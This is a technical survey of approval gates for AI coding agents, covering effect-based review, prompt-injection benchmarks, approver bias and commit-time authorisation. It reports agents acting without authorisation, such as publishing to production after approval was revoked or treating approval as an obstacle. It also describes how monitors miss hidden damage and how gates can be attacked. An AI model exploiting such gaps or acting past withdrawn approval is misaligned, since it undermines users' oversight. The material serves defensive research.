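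Telling a model to ignore hostile text doesn't guarantee that it will, because it still reads the text. Anthropic keeps tool results away from auto mode's classifier for this reason, and also found that adding them, together with the agent's own messages, made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. An approver of effects has to see some project text, but a harness can limit it by putting file names and diffs in labelled fields, capping their length and leaving out the agent's explanations.

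### Choosing the approver

Fixed rules are the best approver when the manifest is exact, because they are fast and give the same answer every time. They do badly when the decision depends on the purpose of an effect. For example, the rules that originally scored SABER, the benchmark of risky development requests, counted any deletion from a database as destruction, even when the user had asked the agent to remove expired rows.

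A person knows best what the request meant, but has limited patience. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, although they saw only the commands, not their effects. People seem to like seeing effects. Participants in Horowitz and Heer's study of ShellVis rated its staging of file changes 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and one reported usually having to build such checks into scripts by hand. The study did not measure how many harmful changes the participants would have caught.

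The agent itself has the most context for judging the effects and costs little extra, but it tends to be lenient about its own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed planted instructions. In a test on ordinary bug fixes, the chance that a correct patch received a higher rating than a faulty one fell from 99% in a new conversation to 92% when the patch was in an earlier turn, and to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same turn it wrote it. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

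The bias came mainly from the action's place in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. An independent approver therefore doesn't have to be a different model, because a separate call to the same model with a fresh context removes most of the bias.

Trębacz and colleagues give another reason for reviewing Codex's actions in a separate call. The main agent's goal is to finish the task, so it may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. Such a reviewer can judge an unforeseen effect against the request, but it can also misread the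 evidence or answer differently on another run.

These approvers can work together. Rules can accept effects that match an exact manifest and refuse those it forbids, a separate model can judge the rest, and the user can decide the few cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

### SABER and YoloFS-Ext

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. One, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), places an agent in a project with files, settings and a Git history, and judges what it does there instead of what it writes. Wu and colleagues used the 682 of its 716 tasks that need only a shell. In 275 of these, someone has planted instructions in the project or in a tool's output. Another 174 contain no attack but offer the agent a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 233, the request sounds reasonable but something in the workspace,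 such as a warning in a README, shows that carrying it out directly would be harmful.

The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, tests whether an approver can detect harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. Wu and colleagues built it from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had made to test YoloFS. In each task, the user asks the agent to do something routine by running a tool in the project. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. The harmful step is in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without source code.

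Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command, differing only in that the twin's tool leaves out the harmful step. An approver that sees only the request and command cannot tell the two apart, and any block of the twin's command is a false block. The researchers ran all 204 tools to confirm the labels, and a program judged each outcome from the final files. As a further check, two models given the tools' full code and effects labelled every task correctly in 1,224 judgements.

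SABER's labels are less certain because it combines rules with a model's judgement. Wu and colleagues found that its rules marked some harmless commands as harmful. For example, the rules counted a search for the text `scp` as running `scp`, a program that copies files to other machines. Wu and colleagues corrected the rules and applied them to every system, which lowered Caper's harm rate from 9.0% to 6.7%. Caper had the lowest rate under both versions of the rules.

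### Results by type of approver

The comparison includes *CARE*'s rule-based gate, three guardrail models (language models trained to judge whether requests or actions are safe), YoloFS, and auto mode. All runs in the table used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Caper's approver was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The last column gives the percentage of safe twins in which the approver blocked the tool's command, and all other figures are percentages of tasks.

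| System | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| *CARE* (rules, then a model) | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard (guardrail model) | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (guardrail model) | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail model) | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
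| YoloFS (agent reviews its own changes) | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

Caper's harm rate on YoloFS-Ext is lower than auto mode's, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The 95% intervals are 4.0% to 14.7% for Caper and 53.1% to 71.5% for auto mode. The intervals on SABER don't overlap either (5.0% to 9.1%, and 12.2% to 18.0%). The difference in blocked twins is much less certain because the counts are only one and four.

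The systems that read text mostly failed to distinguish dangerous tools from safe ones. Auto mode blocked the tool's command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of their safe twins, and TS-Guard blocked it in 8.8% of each. Caper blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands but rarely the harmful one. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no approval system, possibly because it stopped the agent from inspecting the tool before running it.

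The fairest comparison with auto mode is Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same harness, agent and approver model. Harm fell from 14.8% with auto mode to 10.0% with Caper on SABER, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext. However, Caper's approver also received tool outputs and had different instructions, so the effects report may not account for the whole reduction. The figures also don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because the researchers replaced Anthropic's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna.

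On SABER, Caper reduced harm, but agents also safely completed fewer tasks (48.6%, compared with 57.4% without approval). Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands, and at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that the total of safe outcomes hardly changed (67.8% against 66.6%), but this total includes tasks in which the agent properly refused or stopped to ask. Runs with neither harm nor a safe outcome rose from about 14% to about 26%, so many of the runs that would have caused harm seem to have ended with the task unfinished instead.

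Caper's advantage also varied with the kind of harm. Information leaks fell from 27.2% to 4.3% and code tampering from 16.7% to 2.6%. File destruction fell only from 14.9% to 10.6%, and *CARE*'s rules did slightly better there, at 8.5%. A deletion is often visible in the command, so observing the deletion itself adds less.

### Which evidence made the difference

To find out what the effects report contributed, the researchers changed the approver's input on YoloFS-Ext and kept the model the same:

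| Approver's input | Harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. These predictions reduced harm at least as much as observation did, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked every twin with a compiled tool, which the model could not read, but also 46.2% of those with a single readable script. Even a good prediction apparently left the approver too unsure to allow the command. Observing the run removed nearly all of this caution.

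Caper normally gives the approver the full dialogue, but the approver did better when it saw only the command and the observed effects. One task ended in harm instead of eight, and the approver blocked no twins. The difference is only seven tasks, each run once, but it is plausible. In YoloFS-Ext, the damaged file is never one that the request mentions, so the damage looks wrong even to an approver that doesn't know the request. In ordinary work, the same deletion may be what the user wanted. A harness should therefore give the approver the user's request, but the approver may do better without the rest of the conversation.

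The diffs mattered only for overwritten files, since the approver could see deletions without them. When the diffs were removed, harm occurred in 10 of the 51 overwriting tasks instead of 3, because the approver saw only that a file's size had changed.

A good effects report did not make up for a weak approver. With a less capable model as the approver, showing the observed effects reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm stayed high (25.5% without the effects and 33.3% with them). The weaker model approved more actions overall without getting better at detecting damage.

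The effects report did not slow approval and added little to its cost. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 6.4 seconds with the report and at least 11.4 seconds without it. Including the cost of running the agent, a SABER task cost $0.019 with the report, $0.017 with the same approver but no report, and $0.006 with no approval.

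### Why YoloFS did better in its own tests

Zhong and colleagues report much better results for YoloFS than Wu and colleagues do in their comparison. Zhong's group ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 11 tasks with hidden damage, all in projects of 10 to 41 lines. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In one of these, it saw that a "formatter" had deleted two documentation files, undid the deletion, and then read the script. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten tasks.

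In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, it treated the deletion of `src/` as a normal part of deployment and new contents in `config.json` as a normal result of installation. Zhong and colleagues don't count these as failures, because the changes were still staged and the user could have rejected them.

They also used the 112 simple file tasks described earlier to check that YoloFS doesn't hinder routine work. Claude Code with YoloFS needed about one tool call per task. Codex completed every task but averaged 1.8 calls, because it often tried a command inside its sandbox and then had to ask to rerun it outside. These tasks contain no hidden damage, so the results show how convenient YoloFS is but not how well it protects against damage.

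In Wu and colleagues' rerun, 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. The set-up differed from the original in several important ways. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash instead of Sonnet 4.6. The researchers reproduced what the agent sees of YoloFS (the change summaries, the commands for going back and the official guide) without installing the filesystem itself. They blocked nothing, so YoloFS's questions about sensitive paths never appeared. Most importantly, they judged the staged files before any user had reviewed them.

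By that standard, the original result would be harm in 3 of 11 tasks, or 27%. With so few tasks, the 95% interval is about 10% to 57%, which includes 35.3%. The two studies' results are therefore fairly consistent on how often an agent overlooks hidden damage. The studies differ in whether they rely on the user to catch the damage the agent misses, and neither measured how often users would.

### Judging before the commit and from outside the agent

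Wu and colleagues conclude from the rerun that observing effects is not enough, and that something outside the agent has to judge them before the commit. The agent rolled back at least once in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It never rolled back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Rolling back mostly worked, but the agent often didn't judge it necessary.

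The comparison supports the conclusion without proving it, because Caper and YoloFS differ in more than timing and independence. Caper's approver is another model, instructed to look for harm. Independence is also of little use if the approver can't recognise the damage. The weaker approver judged from outside the agent, before the commit and with a full effects report, but 33.3% of the tasks were still harmed, almost the same as with YoloFS.

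The argument for deciding early is strongest for effects that leave the machine, since nobody can recall a credential after a command has sent it. For local files, a later decision can still work as long as the changes stay staged, but waiting seems to make the work harder to finish. Inside Claude Code, agents safely completed 40.2% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 22.5% with YoloFS. Caper undoes only the blocked command and gives the agent a reason, whereas an agent that notices damage later has to work out what to undo.

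The best evidence for independence comes from Khullar and colleagues, who kept the action the same and changed only its place in the conversation. But their models rated patches and proposed actions, not recorded effects. A direct test would give one model the same effects report twice before the commit, once as the next message in the agent's own conversation and once in a new conversation. Until someone runs that test, a fresh context is a sensible precaution, since it requires nothing beyond the separate call that Caper already makes.

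### One harmful command in a thousand

Half of the tasks in YoloFS-Ext are dangerous, but most commands in daily work are harmless. Even a low false-block rate then produces more false blocks than correct ones. Let h be the share of commands that are harmful, d the share of harmful commands that the gate blocks, and f the share of harmless commands that it blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

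dh / (dh + f(1 − h)).

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is harmful:

| Gate and source of the rates | d | f | Harmful commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caper, on YoloFS-Ext | 84.3% | 1.0% | 0.84 | 10 | 8% |
| Auto mode, on YoloFS-Ext | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.04 | 39 | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, in Anthropic's tests | 83% | 0.4% | 0.83 | 4 | 17% |

With Caper's rates, about one block in 13 would be correct. An approver with only the dialogue and the command would block about 617 of the 999 harmless commands. The two rows for auto mode differ so much because the harmful actions in Anthropic's test came from real sessions, where the danger was often visible in the text. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that auto mode is better than Caper.

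Ten false blocks in 1,000 commands are tolerable if the agent can recover from them without help. Anthropic reports that a false block usually leads to only one retry. If each block went to the user, 12 out of 13 would be false alarms, and the user might soon stop reading them. The checking takes longer than the retries. At about 3.7 seconds per command, including the staged run, 1,000 approvals would add roughly an hour and cost about $1.30. This is a good reason to let a quick text check handle commands like `pwd`.

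The 1.0% is also uncertain. It comes from a single blocked twin, and its 95% interval is 0.2% to 5.3%, or 2 to 53 false blocks per 1,000. The researchers counted a block only when Caper stopped the command that runs the tool. Their totals imply that Caper also blocked some other command in at least four more twins, though some of those blocks may have been justified.

More importantly, the twins may not resemble ordinary commands. They come from only 13 tiny projects, and each tool does exactly what the user asked. A real package installation changes thousands of files, starts many processes and needs the network. Its effects report has to leave out more, so the approver has more reason for doubt. Caper's 23.7% block rate on SABER isn't a better estimate of the false-block rate for daily work, because SABER's tasks invite harm and many of the blocks were correct. Estimating that rate requires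 recordings of daily work.

### How to test a gate

A team that wants to know whether a gate works in its own projects could test it as follows:

1. **Build paired tasks.** Give each dangerous task a safe twin with the same request and command, and run both to confirm the labels. Include pairs in which the same effect is wanted in one task and unwanted in the other, which YoloFS-Ext lacks.
2. **Vary the harm and how deeply it is hidden.** Use the four levels from YoloFS-Ext, but add reads of secrets, network attempts and deferred effects to its deletions and overwrites. Report each level separately. Caper's harm rate was 3.8% for single scripts and 15.4% for chains of scripts, although the latter is only four tasks out of 26.
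3. **Add ordinary work.** Replay recorded sessions and count every false block. If a gate makes no false blocks in n independent commands, the 95% upper limit for its rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 commands.
4. **Use the real harness and agent.** When Hu and colleagues ran 100 tasks in three harnesses, the average harm rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%, but the share of runs in which the agent failed or refused needlessly rose from 11.3% to over 20% in two of them.
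5. **Repeat each run.** Wu and colleagues ran each task once, so their results can't separate damage that the approver always misses from damage it misses occasionally. Five runs per task would begin to show the difference.
6. **Calculate honest intervals.** Five runs of one task are not five independent tasks, and neither are eight tasks built from one project. To get a realistic interval, resample whole projects. Compare two gates on the same tasks and count those on which they disagree.
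7. **Measure what users would notice.** Record completed tasks, unnecessary refusals, cost per task, and both the median and the slowest delays.
8. **Test code that adapts to the gate.** Neither benchmark contains a program written to mislead Caper. People who know how the gate works should write such programs in an isolated environment, and keep some of them from the gate's developers.

The held-back programs show whether a fix works beyond the examples that prompted it. Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier after Apollo Research first tested it, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old version had caught. A team should therefore rerun the whole test after every change to the approver's model, its instructions or the effects report.

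## Committing only what was approved

An approval covers the effects a command had in one staged run. Before the harness applies those changes, somebody may edit the files or withdraw the approval. Programmers call the interval between a check and the action it covers the check-to-use gap, or TOCTOU (time of check to time of use).

Suppose a project has this settings file, `limits.toml`:

```
max_users = 100
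region = "eu"
log = "info"
timeout = 30
```

The agent runs the project's script `tune.py`, which doubles the timeout.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness runs the script on a staged copy and records one effect: `timeout` changes from 30 to 60 |
| 10:01 | The user approves the change |
| 10:02 | The user lowers `max_users` to 80 in the real file, or withdraws the approval |
| 10:03 | The harness applies the change |

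At 10:03 the harness is relying on facts from 10:00 and a decision from 10:01. If the user has edited the file, applying the change may destroy the edit. If the user has only withdrawn the approval, the files are unchanged, so comparing them cannot reveal the withdrawal.

### Three ways to commit

The simplest method is to keep the files that the staged run produced. The harness copies the staged `limits.toml` over the real one, which sets `timeout` to 60 but also silently undoes the user's edit by returning `max_users` to 100. A YoloFS commit likewise installs each staged file at its path, so the harness should first check that the real file hasn't changed since it was staged. The check is unnecessary if nobody else can write to the files. Caper comes close to this, because the agent has its own container and proposes one command at a time. However, copying the finished work into a directory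 that other people use can still overwrite their edits.

A second method is to store the change as a diff and a hash of each original file, then apply the diff only if the hashes still match. Here the hash of `limits.toml` has changed, so the harness refuses to apply the diff and the user's edit survives. This is a false block, since the two changes don't conflict. The harness also needs hashes of the files that the command read, such as a `hardware.json` that `tune.py` used to choose the timeout.

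The third method is to run the command again and refuse if the effects differ. The second run must also use a staged copy, because otherwise its effects would occur before the harness could compare them. The script reads the current file, changes `timeout` from 30 to 60 as before, and leaves `max_users` at 80. The recorded change is the same, so the harness can commit it. If the user had instead lowered `timeout` to 20, the script would change it to 40, and the harness would refuse.

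| Method | User changed `max_users` to 80 | User changed `timeout` to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the staged file | Loses the user's edit | Loses the user's edit |
| Stored diff with hashes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Run again and compare | Commits, with both changes | Refuses, because the result would be 40 |

Running the command again takes longer and can cause false blocks when effects depend on the time or on randomness. It also requires comparing changed lines, since the hash of the whole file would differ. Without that comparison, nothing limits the second run to the effects of the first. This is the case when Codex reruns a blocked command outside its sandbox, as it often did in the tests by Zhong and colleagues, because the user has approved only the command's text.

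The methods can be combined. The harness applies the stored diff if all the hashes match. Otherwise, it runs the command again on a fresh staged copy and requests approval again only if the effects have changed.

Even then, an editor can save the file in the short gap between the harness comparing the hashes and writing the file. Ordinary filesystems have no operation that replaces a file only if it still has the expected contents. Git has such an operation for branches, which moves a branch to a new commit only if the branch still points to a given old one.

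### Merging concurrent edits in Aegis OS

Refusing every changed file becomes a nuisance when several agents work on one project. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that merges their changes where it can. Each agent works in its own staged copy of the project, and the system keeps a baseline, which is the project as it was when the agent started or last committed. When the agent commits, the system compares three versions of each file: the baseline, the real file and the agent's staged file.

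- If the real file still equals the baseline, Aegis OS installs the staged file.
- If both have changed but on different lines, it combines the changes.
- If both have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it refuses the entire commit and reports the line numbers.

Aegis OS checks every file before it writes any of them, so a conflict in one file doesn't leave the changes half-committed. For `limits.toml`, it would keep both `max_users = 80` and `timeout = 60`, but it would refuse to commit if the user had changed `timeout` to 20.

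Changes on different lines can still conflict in meaning. In one of Zhao's tests, one agent renames the function `calc_fee` while another adds a call to the old name further down the file. The merge succeeds, but the program no longer compiles. Aegis OS can run a check such as the compiler on the merged files in the agent's sandbox before it commits. The check caught the error in all ten trials. Aegis OS also rejected all ten commits in which two agents had changed the same line. The trials repeat one conflict of each kind, so they show that the mechanism works but not how many conflicts it would catch in real projects.

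The order of the steps leaves another gap. Aegis OS brings recent changes into the staged copy, runs the compiler, and then compares the files once more before writing. If somebody saves a change on a different line while the compiler is running, Aegis OS merges it during the last comparison without compiling the combined version. Repeating the compiler check whenever the last comparison finds a new change would close this gap.

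Nobody may have seen the merged file, which is also a problem for exact-effect authorisation. The approver accepted `timeout = 60` in a file with `max_users = 100`, and might have decided differently if `max_users` had been 80. For settings and security rules, the harness should show the approver the merged result. For ordinary source code, passing the tests again may be enough.

By default the user approves each commit, but Aegis OS also offers a lease, which lets an agent commit without further prompts for a set time, such as an hour. Build scripts, Git hooks and automated workflows still need individual approval. Using recordings of 52 work sessions from one organisation, Zhao calculated that leases would cut prompts to 1.12% of tool calls, from 28.54% with a list of allowed commands. But a lease only limits what an agent can commit. It doesn't approve exact effects, because the user accepts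 in advance whatever the agent writes to most of the project.

### A justification for the exact effect

Hashes and merges deal with changed files. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the other case in the timeline, where the approval itself has changed. It proposes commit-time authorisation, a rule that at the moment an effect takes hold, at least one complete and current justification must authorise exactly that effect.

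A justification J has five parts:

- a **grant** g, such as a user's approval
- **premises** F, the facts on which the approval depends, such as the version of a file
- **dependencies** D, the steps that have to finish first, such as a test run
- a **binding** b, which identifies the effect by its target, its operation and a hash of its contents
- a **path** r, the route by which the action reaches the commit, such as a task that nobody has cancelled

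Let a be the effect that is about to occur and s the state at that moment. In slightly simplified notation, J is valid if

Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, a, s) ∧ Current(F, s) ∧ Ready(D, s) ∧ Bound(b, a) ∧ Eligible(r, s).

In words, J contains every part the policy requires, each part comes from a source entitled to supply it, and all the parts belong to J. The grant is still in force and covers this effect. The premises are still true, the dependencies have finished, the binding matches the effect, and the path is still open. The policy must always require a grant and a binding, but it can leave out other parts that don't apply.

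The effect may occur if

∃ J: Valid(J).

A change can still be committed if one justification for it is stale, as long as another is complete. For example, if two people have approved the same change and one withdraws, the other approval is sufficient.

### Two approvals that authorise nothing together

The condition Coherent(J) is easy to overlook. Santos-Grueiro explains it with an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42 in a ticket system:

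1. The ticket is at version 7, and its owner gives approval 3 for the change.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
4. The owner revokes approval 4. Nobody has revoked approval 3.

| Justification | Is the grant in force? | Is the premise current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes, it names version 8 |
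| Grant from 3, premise from 4 | Yes | Yes |

A service that checks the two columns separately would accept the last row, because approval 3 is in force and the version number is correct. But the owner gave approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket and has withdrawn the only approval for version 8, so no approval in force covers the change to the current ticket.

The check must confirm that one justification meets all the requirements, not just that each requirement has some valid evidence. Each part of the evidence therefore carries the identifier of the justification for which its source issued it, and the check rejects any combination of parts issued for different justifications. If approval 4 were still in force, its own grant and premise would be enough, and the stale approval 3 would make no difference.

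The same mistake can happen with patches. A reviewer approves a patch to `deploy.yml`, a colleague edits the file, and the reviewer approves the patch again but then reconsiders. A harness that lists approvals and current file hashes separately could pair the first approval with the newest hash.

### How CommitGate enforces the rule

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, sits in front of the service that makes the effect permanent. It collects signed statements from the systems responsible for the facts and selects a complete justification. The agent can request a particular justification but can't supply or alter the evidence. The service then repeats the check in the same indivisible step as the write, for example inside a database transaction. A revocation before this step therefore stops the write, while one after it leaves an effect that was authorised when it occurred.

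This works when one service holds both the approval and the data. If they are in separate services, a lock in one doesn't stop changes in the other. For this case, CommitGate uses a reservation, which is a permit for one exact effect that can be used only once and soon expires. The approval service issues the reservation after checking the justification, and the data service uses it up as part of the write.

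A reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner revokes the approval, so a short lifetime is safer. But if the lifetime is too short, legitimate writes arrive after the reservation expires. With 16 workers writing to different targets, about 95% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. With the longer lifetime, a revocation could take effect within roughly a third of a second. When all 16 workers wrote to the same target, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version on which the other 15 permits depended.

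CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than a millisecond on average to the whole sequence, compared with a simpler program that made the same checks. The whole sequence took 47 to 57 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from contacting two services and saving their records. This delay is negligible for a merge or a deployment.

### Evidence that approvals go stale

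Santos-Grueiro looked for this kind of failure in published security advisories and found 17 that met criteria set in advance. Thirteen concern OpenClaw and the other four concern Cursor and Claude Code. The developers have fixed all 17 flaws. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product carried out an action that the approval didn't cover, for example in a different directory. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Both failures therefore occur in released software, but this sample doesn't measure how often.

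A better fingerprint of the workspace would therefore have helped in at most five cases. The other 12 needed a more exact statement of what the user had approved. Most of the fixes check a single fact, but commit-time authorisation must check all the relevant facts together.

Santos-Grueiro then tested coding agents on two old bugs in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent had to fix the bug, test the fix, make a Git commit and publish it to production. In some runs, the release owner silently revoked permission for production after the agent had read the approval. The instructions told the agent to publish to a separately approved test environment if it lost the production approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four runs per condition:

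| Condition | Result in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Approval revoked; the service checks only that the target is unchanged | 12 published to production |
| Approval revoked; the service also checks the approval | None published to production; 11 used the test environment and 1 stopped |
| Approval still in force; the service also checks it | 12 published to production |

The first two results for production follow from the design, because one service ignored revocations and the other enforced them. The experiment is more informative about the agents. All the code passed its tests, including the code in the 12 unauthorised releases, so an ordinary benchmark would have counted those runs as successes. None of the agents checked the approval's status before trying to publish. Most of them found the permitted alternative after a refusal, so their work wasn't wasted. Two smaller models also took part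 but rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about revocation.

Telling the agent about a change helps, but not enough to replace the check. In another experiment, agents worked on 18 tasks with an instruction to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, an owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact on which it depended. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised effect, on a service that made no check of its own:

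| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could ask for the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter refused some requests. Some failures in the first column were unavoidable because the agent had no way to discover a withdrawn approval. But GPT-5.6 Sol also went ahead in 8 of the 14 cases where rereading the data would have revealed the change. Even a careful agent can receive a notice only after it has sent the request.

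An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In a test with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, all five models put two changes to the same ticket in a single message. Both changes were approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first moved it to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain's standard approval step still carried out both, but with the added check, the service refused the second. A harness that asks for approval of several effects at once should therefore commit them together as one set.

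### Merging a pull request

A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to a project's shared code. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a check at the commit to merging pull requests written by an agent. A reviewer reads the diff and the test results on a website and approves the merge. When a person merges through the website, the login that identifies the reviewer also authorises the merge. But an agent may hold a credential that allows it to merge, so it could do so without the review.

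In their design, only a small trusted program called the adapter holds the credential. Each approval is a record in a ledger to which programs can add entries but not change old ones. The adapter merges only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the workflow actually took include the required approval.
2. The reviewer decided under the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed at the start.
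3. The hash of what the adapter is about to merge equals the hash in the approval. If the reviewer edited the change, the hash of the edited version counts.
4. If the approval reuses an earlier decision or comes from an automatic rule, the policy allows this, and the system has written a new record for the present case.

Code hosts already provide part of this. GitHub, for example, can cancel an approval when someone pushes a change to the diff, which protects against an agent that adds code after the review. GitHub also performs the merge itself, so the rule applies to every program that requests a merge, unless its account has permission to bypass the rule. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, GitHub doesn't tie the approval to a fixed copy of the evidence, a policy version or the steps the workflow took. They accept that their design adds little where a team's tools already keep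 such records.

A diff can also stay the same while the result of merging it changes. Suppose a reviewer approves a pull request that adds a call to `calc_fee`, and a colleague then merges another that renames the function. The approved diff is unchanged, so the approval stands, but the merged program doesn't compile. GitHub can require the branch to be up to date and retested before a merge, which would catch this error. An exact approval would cover the hash of the whole merged project, so it would lapse as soon as the target branch changed. Guarded Commits gives this protection only if the team hashes the merged project, not just the diff.

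The second condition has a drawback. Because the system fixes the policy version at the start, none of the four conditions tests whether the policy has since become stricter, or whether the reviewer has withdrawn the approval. Fixing the version makes it clear afterwards which rules applied, but a merge that waits for two days could go through under old rules. Santos-Grueiro's check of the current grant would fill this gap, and the two designs fit together well:

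| Part of the justification | Merging a pull request | Deploying a program |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The reviewer's approval is still in force | The release owner's approval for production is still in force |
| Premises | The target branch is where it was at the review | The server still runs the version that the new one should replace |
| Dependencies | The required tests have passed | The build and the database backup have finished |
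| Binding | Hash of the merged project | Hashes of the program and its settings, and the server's name |
| Path | Nobody has closed the pull request | Nobody has cancelled the release |

For a merge, Git can check the target branch and move it in one step. Santos-Grueiro's release service stores the approval in the same Git repository, so it can check both the approval and the branch in that step. Many servers have no such operation for deployments. The adapter then has to make its last check immediately before the release, which leaves a short gap between the two. If no reply comes back, the adapter must check whether the release went through before it tries again.

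Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on recorded data, not on a live system. Their program for checking the first condition gave the right answer on all 999 artificial workflows. They also used records of 33,056 agent-written pull requests to estimate how often a past decision could replace a new review. Requiring an exact match would have avoided only 0.9% of the reviews. Adding a rule that automatically merges documentation changes raised this to 8.5%, with about 0.1% of all decisions differing from the recorded ones. The records didn't include the reviewers' credentials, so a real system may be able to skip a smaller share of reviews. Few pull request approvals can be reused when the match must be exact, so most of the savings have to come from rules about low-risk files.

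### What these designs assume

The designs work only if every route to the effect passes through the check. Aegis OS protects the project only if the user turns off the agent's ordinary file and shell tools or redirects them through it. Guarded Commits depends on keeping the merge credential from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Cursor usually run shell commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could merge changes directly. The remedy is to give the agent an account that can propose changes but not merge or deploy them.

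The policy must also name every relevant fact. If an approval of `make clean` depends on the Makefile but not on a script that the Makefile calls, an edit to the script leaves the approval valid. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every commit through the protected step has a valid justification. The same work includes a counterexample showing that an incomplete policy can permit a forbidden effect. Another researcher's reimplementation of the method, run on a different set of attacks, let through invalid commits in 44.5% of cases. Santos-Grueiro replies that it used a different policy and that the attacks also tested requirements outside his rule.

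Naming too many facts causes false blocks. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so the service refused several changes because somebody had edited an unrelated field. For a staged command, the recorded reads are a good first list of premises. The developer can then remove files that don't affect the decision, such as logs and caches, and add facts that a trace can't contain, such as who may approve a release.
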